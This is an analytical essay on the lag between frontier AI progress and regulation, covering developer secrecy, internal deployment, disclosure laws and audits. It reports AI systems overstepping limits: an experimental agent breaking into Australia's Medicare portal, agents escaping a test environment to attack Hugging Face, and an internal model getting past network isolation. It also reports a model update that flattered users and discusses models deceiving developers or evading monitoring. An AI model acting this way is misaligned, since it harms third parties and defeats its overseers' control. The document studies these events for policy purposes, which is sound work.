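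However, a new technology does not always need a new law. Australia already had offences against breaking into computers when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, and ministers immediately asked whether the company had committed one. They did not know how those offences apply when no person meant to break in. Existing law often covers a new problem only in part, as it did here. The UK committee similarly found that many existing laws may cover AI but called the overall landscape "patchy and confused".

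The European Union's AI Act shows how long a new law can take. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft regulated AI mainly by its use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and setting strict duties for high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can be put to any of these uses. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models to its version in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. METR's measure had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly fiftyfold between the proposal and the Act's coming into force.

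Even then, most of the Act did not apply. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce the model duties until a year later. The main high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force six days before that date. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission had argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. If the dates do not change again, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

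The postponement is weak evidence about the regulation of frontier developers, because it concerns particular uses of AI and not the development of general-purpose models. The slow start also had one advantage. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a few months, the Act would have had no rules for the models behind ChatGPT, and legislators would have had to start again. The final Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and legislators let the Commission adjust that threshold without a new Act.

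### The Collingridge dilemma

Legislators who act early risk regulating the wrong thing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car, whose worst problem, a British royal commission thought in the early twentieth century, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People already depended on cars when they came to understand what cars would do to cities and the air.

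Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes, actively look for them, and prefer options they can easily reverse.

The Medicare case only partly fits the dilemma. No customers depended on the experimental model, and OpenAI could quickly change how it tested its models once it knew of the problem. It blocked live internet access in those research environments and had its models read stored copies of web pages instead. A government would find it much harder to make such a change to an agent that thousands of businesses used every day.

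Nobody knew in 1906 how the motor car would affect cities, whereas frontier AI developers already have some of the missing knowledge while a model is still easy to change. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before any official did. Earlier disclosure could therefore make the dilemma less severe, although it would not help with effects that only appear once millions of people use a system.

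### Is the debate ahead of the technology?

Some researchers think the real problem is the opposite, that companies, journalists and campaigners talk about AI as if it could already do things that it may not do for decades. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world.

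"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between improvements in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Benchmarks mostly measure the methods. GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam is weak evidence of how well it could do a lawyer's job, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Adoption is slower still because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get much benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, people have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

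On this account, legislators have more time than METR's chart suggests. They should watch what people use AI for and strengthen existing defences, and drastic laws against speculative dangers could do real harm. The case of GPT-2 offers some support. When OpenAI finally released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that by "normal" they do not mean trivial or predictable. A technology can spread slowly and still have effects that nobody expected.

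The results of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor on some points. Agents still do worse at real research work than at METR's tasks. OpenAI responded to its agents' break-ins with fairly ordinary security measures, such as tighter network restrictions and better monitoring, much as the two would recommend. Kwon described the Australian breaches as "not super sophisticated".

But slow adoption protects people from a technology only if it has to be adopted before it can affect them. Services Australia had not bought the model that broke into its portal, and neither had anyone else. OpenAI only had to run it with an internet connection. For risks of this kind, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives legislators no extra time.

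Experts haven't generally expected too much of AI, either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that they had done it. In a 2026 study, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. These findings count against the idea that hype has led informed people to overestimate what the systems can do. They don't show that experts underestimate how fast AI will change the economy, because the forecasts are about benchmarks, where Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect quick progress.

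Public debate can be ahead of the technology in some ways and behind it in others. Someone may expect human extinction within five years but never have heard of internal deployment. Expectations also rise and fall with each product launch. Many people found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025 and concluded that progress was stalling, although METR's time-horizon estimate for it was more than four times that for o1, released only eight months earlier.

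Disclosure depends less than most other policies on how early or late the debate is. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. In November 2025 its lead authors published an article with Narayanan and Kapoor. The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI might overtake humans, but they agreed that developers should be more transparent and that governments need to be able to follow what the industry is doing.

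## Secrecy: what developers keep back and why

Some of the lag between a development and the public's response is deliberate. Secrecy means a developer chooses not to tell people something they would want to know. Restricting access is different, because a company can describe a model in detail and still let almost nobody use it.

### Why companies keep secrets

The most common motive for secrecy is commercial. Developers spend heavily to find out which training methods work, and rivals who read about those methods benefit without paying for the research. Companies therefore treat a model's size, its training data and how it was trained as trade secrets.

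Developers also have to protect their models from theft. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers keep the weights secret, along with any details of their security that would help a thief. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability by training a cheaper model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. This gives companies a reason to limit who can use their best models.

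A developer may also withhold a capability because people could use it to do harm. OpenAI gave this reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019.

Companies seldom admit that they withheld information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, so outsiders usually have to guess at their motives. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about its technology. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers and seemed to have no links to a foreign government. They may have believed this, but their decision also spared the company bad publicity for more than a year.

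Different motives for secrecy justify keeping back different things. For example, commercial competition is a reason to hide a training method but not an accident.

### Obscurity

Some information is public, but hardly anyone outside a small circle finds or understands it. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Anyone could download it, and specialists took it as a sign that much stronger models were coming. Most other people learned how capable the models had become nearly three years later, by using ChatGPT.

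OpenAI's November 2026 graph of how well its models predict text is a more recent example. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company measures this on data the models have not seen in training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that the data were a snapshot of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The scores are logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of code was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the model that scored 0.76.

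Few newspaper readers could work that out, and the graph can mislead those who try. As thezvi points out, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because the measure leaves out post-training, where OpenAI made most of its progress in those years. People need someone to explain what the companies have already published, and more disclosure would not solve that problem.

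### How open publication declined

AI companies used to publish much more. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a paper that any competitor could use, and OpenAI built GPT on the transformer. OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to encourage researchers to publish their work, but the company wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

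OpenAI withheld the full trained GPT-2 model in 2019 but published a paper on how it worked. Two researchers from Brown University used public information to build a version of the same size and released it that August, about three months before OpenAI released its own. In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the mixture of texts it was trained on, but let people use the model only through a service that the company controlled.

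When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped disclosing how it built its models. The GPT-4 technical report has nearly 100 pages, mostly on performance and risks, but gives no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in the report, without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

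Google DeepMind published openly for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal review of research and could delay "strategic" generative AI papers for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to publish ideas competitors could exploit or results that made its Gemini models look bad.

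Not every developer followed the trend toward secrecy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. OpenAI also went against the trend by releasing a perplexity graph. Hindustan Times calls such figures closely guarded trade secrets and found none from other laboratories to compare them with.

### Why internal deployment matters most

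A developer can use an unreleased system to build the next one. The system writes code, runs experiments and helps decide what to try, and the better system that results can do more of this work. People outside these companies judge the field by released models, which may be a generation or more behind the ones doing this research.

Stix and colleagues, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, explained in April 2025 why companies might keep their best AI systems for internal use. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive staff a developer has. A company that could automate their work would progress faster than its competitors, then use that progress to automate more of the work and extend its lead. Selling access to such a system would help competitors catch up, and might earn less than using it for research. The company would therefore have good reasons to release and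 disclose less.

They also expected companies to take fewer precautions with models used only internally. A public launch pressures a developer to test a model and add safeguards, because a bad product damages the developer's reputation. That pressure is weaker when only employees use the model. Developers already do research with "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request, including harmful ones. Staff may also let an internal model read the company's code, use the company's computers or change the software that will train the model's successor.

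Stix and her colleagues feared two outcomes in particular. A system that secretly pursued its own goals could influence the design of later systems before anyone noticed. Or automated research could give the people running a company so much economic and political power, without governments anticipating it, that democratic institutions could no longer restrain them.

Much of this was speculative, as they acknowledged, because companies had published little about internal use. They had only a few cases as evidence that developers kept models back for long periods. In one, an Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched six months later. These cases show that companies held models back for months, but not that they did so to speed up research.

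Evidence for the research loop has grown since then. OpenAI says its latest models had meaningful design input from AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But the company attributes the steep improvement in its 2026 scores mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation.

### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. The researchers were asked whether developers would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend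 on the company or gave another mixed answer. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 made the broader prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

Interviewees who discussed why developers keep models internal most often mentioned competitive advantage (12 interviews) and the shortage of computing power (10), since a chip that serves a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. Six mentioned security or the risk that others would copy the model. Ten interviewees pointed out that developers need revenue and investors, which gives them a reason to release models. A startup founder thought that researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they forget that the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year.

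The study is a weak basis for a forecast. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. But one interviewee, whose answer was mixed, made a prediction that fits events in 2026 well, which was that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing new models frequently, and both had stronger ones internally.

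### Gaps in the law

A law that applies when a company puts a product on the market can miss a system that the company uses only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, and a bill in the US Congress. All of them addressed internal use to some extent, but Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses.

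It is often unclear whether a law covers a particular internal system. California and New York require developers to assess the risks of a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A model that a few researchers try in March may be doing much of the company's programming by June without anyone ever deciding to deploy it.

Legal assessments also assume that a system changes little between checks. A developer could assess a model in January, then spend February training it further on company code, giving it new tools and connecting it to other systems. Each change might be too small to report under the company's own criteria, even if together they make the model far more capable.

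Regulators depend on the companies to tell them what systems exist, and this is the weakness that matters most for public awareness. The congressional bill would let officials demand code, training data and even weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. New York requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run internally. California and New York also require regular summaries of the risks of internal use, but these are confidential, and officials have no independent way to verify them.

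People outside a company can sometimes notice problems with its internal systems. In 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Kwon and Casper's claim that internal systems produce none of the signals that reveal problems with a released product, such as user complaints or tests by outside researchers, is therefore too strong. However, outsiders can notice an internal system in this way only once it has reached them, and usually because it has done damage.

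### Late 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all. One possibility was to let outsiders use the models through products for business, science or mathematics without giving them the full system.

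The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But their claim that stronger models exist is well supported. OpenAI's graph includes one, and according to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The claim that the companies can't reliably control these models is much harder for outsiders to check.

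OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The Hugging Face attack supports the spokesperson's first point, since OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a model that only its own staff used.

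### Three hard cases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected users, chiefly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. METR published an estimate of its time horizon, so interested readers could still learn roughly how capable it was. The public could not check Anthropic's claims by using the model, which is a loss, but a smaller one than not knowing the model existed.

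GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify because most people have access to part of it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI disclosed this restriction, so it withheld a dangerous capability without concealing that it existed. But a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal learns nothing about how well the unrestricted version could help. Millions of people can use a model and still underestimate it if they haven't read about the restriction.

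In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly published mathematical results while keeping back the models that produced them. In February it shared attempts at ten research problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May it shared a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it later published ten more results from an internal version of Astra (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 28 August it began training another model. By 21 September it had announced that this model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*).

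Some mathematicians complained that they couldn't check claims without proofs. An independent advisory group set up by OpenAI urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

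Once OpenAI had published its model's proofs, outsiders could check them without having the model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have formal versions that a computer can check. OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so readers could see that the published successes came from a much larger number of attempts. But the proofs are obscure to non-specialists, so most people have to rely on mathematicians to tell them what the model achieved.

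The episode also suggests that companies are quicker to share good news. OpenAI told the public about the model's mathematics within 24 days of starting to train it, before outsiders could verify the claims. Yet by its own account, it spent 29 days checking the facts before it told Australian officials about the Medicare breach. Two cases from one company cannot prove a general rule, but they show that a developer does not always wait for verification before announcing something.

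### The argument for secrecy

A general defence of secrecy needs three premises:

1. Publishing information about frontier AI helps attackers and rivals.
2. The harm from this is greater than the public's gain.
3. The companies can judge when that is so.

There is good evidence that publication helps rivals. OpenAI admitted that its perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Helping a rival hurts the company first, but it could also harm the public if it made the competition faster and more careless. Anthropic relied on a similar argument when it redacted METR's report.

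Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on the information. Security researchers publish software flaws because the maker can then fix them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that this reasoning may not apply to AI, because society can't fix its vulnerability to convincing fake text, for example, as easily as a company can fix a program. A developer also can't recall weights once people have copied them. This is a strong argument for keeping weights and detailed attack methods secret, but a weak one for withholding the date of a breach or the fact that a model exists. Secrecy may also delay others only briefly, as the copy of GPT-2 showed.

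The harm from disclosure is difficult to weigh against the public's gain because the gain is spread out and often delayed. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 did not come true during the months it could observe the partial releases, but a stronger model could be more dangerous. Besides providing technical knowledge, disclosure helps people prepare for a new capability, voters decide how much the subject matters to them, and legislators ask better questions. Kwon and Casper add that today's decisions about internal systems determine which products will exist later, so people have an interest in those decisions even if every released product is safe. A developer that considers only how an attacker might use a document will overlook these public benefits and interests.

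The claim that companies can judge what to keep secret is the weakest of the three. Companies know their models best, and an official with no technical staff could easily publish something dangerous or suppress something harmless. But any harm disclosure does to business or reputation falls on the company, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Even an honest executive may find a safety reason for secrecy more convincing when it also protects the company's lead.

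An independent reviewer could examine the secret material and decide what the public should know. METR did part of this at Anthropic, although the company could still redact the report. This arrangement answers the objection about self-interest only if the company does not make the final decision about what to disclose.

### What companies can reveal without revealing methods

Incidents are usually the easiest to disclose, because a company can describe what happened and how it responded without telling competitors how to train a model. OpenAI described the Medicare breach without publishing instructions for breaking in. On 18 November it disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal research model had got past the barriers isolating it from the network, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制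 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

Companies can say that they are using an unreleased model, what kinds of work it does and whether they have tested it, without describing how they made it. Researchers have proposed several ways of reporting such facts, including system cards for internal models.

Disclosing capabilities is more difficult, because news that something is possible can help a rival. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that models could solve much harder problems if they reasoned at length before answering. It hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model, partly to protect its competitive advantage, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Once competitors know that an approach works, they know where to spend their money, much as other governments learned from the first atomic bomb that one could be built.

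A developer can reduce this problem by reporting what a model can do but not how it learned to do it. For a dangerous capability, it could publish the general level, such as that a model can break into well-defended networks in a test, and give the details only to people who can strengthen the defences. Competitors would still learn something, but they can already assume that other leading companies have better models than they have released, while most of the public has never heard of internal deployment.

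## Disclosure: what developers publish and what the law requires

Disclosure is the deliberate release of information by a developer, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The developer may release the information to the public, a regulator or an auditor. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach, it disclosed the breach to a government agency but not to the public.

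| Recipient | By choice | Because the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | OpenAI's graph of how well its models predict text | Safety frameworks and launch reports in California |
| A government body | OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach | Reports of serious incidents in California and the EU |
| An auditor or outside tester | Anthropic's internal data, shared with METR | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

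### Reading a system card

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted to selected users in spring 2026. The company disclosed that its staff used the model widely in the later stages of development, and that it set aside 24 hours to test the model's behaviour before giving staff wide access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite both facts as examples of what a company can already reveal about internal use. Readers need no technical training to understand these facts or to ask whether 24 hours was enough.

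Benchmark results are mostly useful to specialists, who know which tests have become too easy and how much a few extra points mean. A figure stated in plain language can still mislead. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but that does not mean its research went four times as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power.

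Like other leading developers' cards, this one omits the model's size and most details of its training data. A card describes a model at launch, so it also cannot include incidents the developer discovers later, such as those Anthropic announced in July.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued that the public learns most from using its products. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that people cannot prepare for a technology they have only read about, and that a company that built a very powerful system in secret would confront society with a sudden change. In his view, a series of smaller releases, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, gives people time to see what the systems can do, adapt to them and write rules, while the company learns from its mistakes when less is at stake.

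The approach has had some success. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users noticed within days that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The company withdrew the update and explained publicly what had gone wrong.

But using a product teaches people only about that product. No ChatGPT user could have discovered in June 2026 that an experimental model had got into an Australian government website. Releases also have to keep up with research if the steps are to stay small, and by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had much stronger models than the public could use. Kwon and Casper contrast this with industries where officials inspect the work before anything reaches a customer. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans for human trials before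 the trials begin.

### California, New York and Illinois

American disclosure law for frontier AI began with California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as a light-touch approach that relies on transparency. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) copy much of SB 53's wording. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law starts to apply the same day, but some of its main duties begin a year later.

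All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

When a developer launches a model, it must also publish a short report with basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why.

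The public sees much less about incidents. Developers report them to officials, but all three states exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are exempt too. Officials compile an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | First anonymised summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | from 1 January 2027 |
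| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | by 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period in Illinois starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a full investigation.

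The annual summaries go to the governor and the legislature. None of the laws explicitly requires officials to publish them, although such documents normally become public. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the summaries anonymous.

The Medicare breach shows how narrow the duty to report is. A "critical safety incident" in all three laws means one of four things:

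- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach killed or injured nobody, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would not have had to report it under any of these laws unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that pointed to a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to being reportable because the agents escaped their test environment, but officials would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk.

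If the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI, which knew about it by 12 August, would have had to report it by 27 August in California, or by 15 August under a 72-hour rule. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. A prompt report would still have gone to American state officials, and SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which they may forward reports.

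No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Only California's attorney general can seek one, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can each seek up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Published frameworks have already let outsiders check a developer's conduct against its stated commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

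Under New York's law, the new office must also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and it may add requirements to report or publish information. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped both outside audits and whistleblower protection, which California and Illinois provide.

### The European Union

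The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches as well as deaths and injuries, so it is broader than the American laws. The public has no general right to see the reports.

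Companies that follow the code also send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. But the report is due when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for a system that stays inside the company is a much more general safety framework.

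Unlike SB 53, European law requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. The summary helps authors who want to know whether a company has used their work, but it doesn't show what the company's unreleased agents are doing.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute overriding the three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head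 of a privacy group, arguing that a president has no authority to abolish state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, posed a more direct threat. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version in which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state rules would survive. The full text had not been published ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing and scope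 of any law uncertain.

Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said at a debate on 1 December that companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a clause that would block state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

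Schruers's argument is stronger for AI law in general than for the three frontier laws. His examples included contradictory rules on checking users' ages. The frontier laws share most of their definitions, exempt small businesses from their heaviest duties, and allow developers to report incidents under any future equivalent federal rules. Companies would mainly have to deal with different deadlines and Illinois's audits.

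### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on what they disclose. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model is and how people use it. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 40. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

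The fall from 58 to 41 is not a fair measure of how much companies changed, because the researchers also made several indicators stricter and added xAI, Midjourney and the two Chinese firms, all of which scored badly. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The totals don't show how much of these declines came from the stricter test.

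Participation is better evidence of a decline because the stricter scoring doesn't affect it. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers may have approached different kinds of companies each year, but Anthropic and Mistral both took part in 2024 and left the researchers to gather the information in 2025.

A high score doesn't mean that a company tells the public what matters most about frontier AI. IBM sells mainly to other businesses and does not build the most capable models. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which compete much closer to the frontier, scored zero for basic information such as a model's size and design. DeepSeek scored only 32 despite releasing its weights, so even a company that lets anyone download its model can disclose little about how the model was made. The scores are also becoming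 dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models assessed, which include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### What to report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues try to fill the largest gap in the laws by working out what companies should report about the models they use internally. They include models that customers can also use, if staff rely on them for sensitive work such as AI research. They sort the information into four categories and consider why a company might object to sharing it.

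| Category | Example of a question | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for instance at hacking? | Rivals could learn its research plans |
| Use | How long do the models work without human direction? | Rivals could copy its methods, and the answer could cause alarm |
| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitoring? | Attackers could find weak points |
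| Governance | Who has access, and which uses are forbidden? | Poor internal controls would be embarrassing |

Their proposal starts with four questions because the answers would be useful and involve little risk. Companies would say how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, what safety measures are in place, what worrying behaviour they look for and how they would respond to it, and how much of the work on their training systems a human expert reviews. The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the details. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

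This would reduce the lag, since people would no longer have to wait for a launch or an accident to hear about an internal model. But Charnock and colleagues leave companies to decide for now what to publish, and they admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a published record could later expose the deception. That deterrent is weaker if false reports are unlikely to be discovered. They also mention the risk that a company may avoid examining its own practices closely if it would have to publish the results.

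### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Audits are meant to let outsiders verify what developers say without making everything public. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust in frontier developers, because some details should stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. An auditor would examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, much as accountants do with a company's finances. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including internal models and how managers make safety decisions.

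"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes four levels of assurance. The first reflects the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which the paper recommends as the next goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when a company changes its systems, since a conclusion can become misleading within days.

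Some developers already give outsiders access to their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring Anthropic uses on its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. They add that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first comparison of risks across companies.

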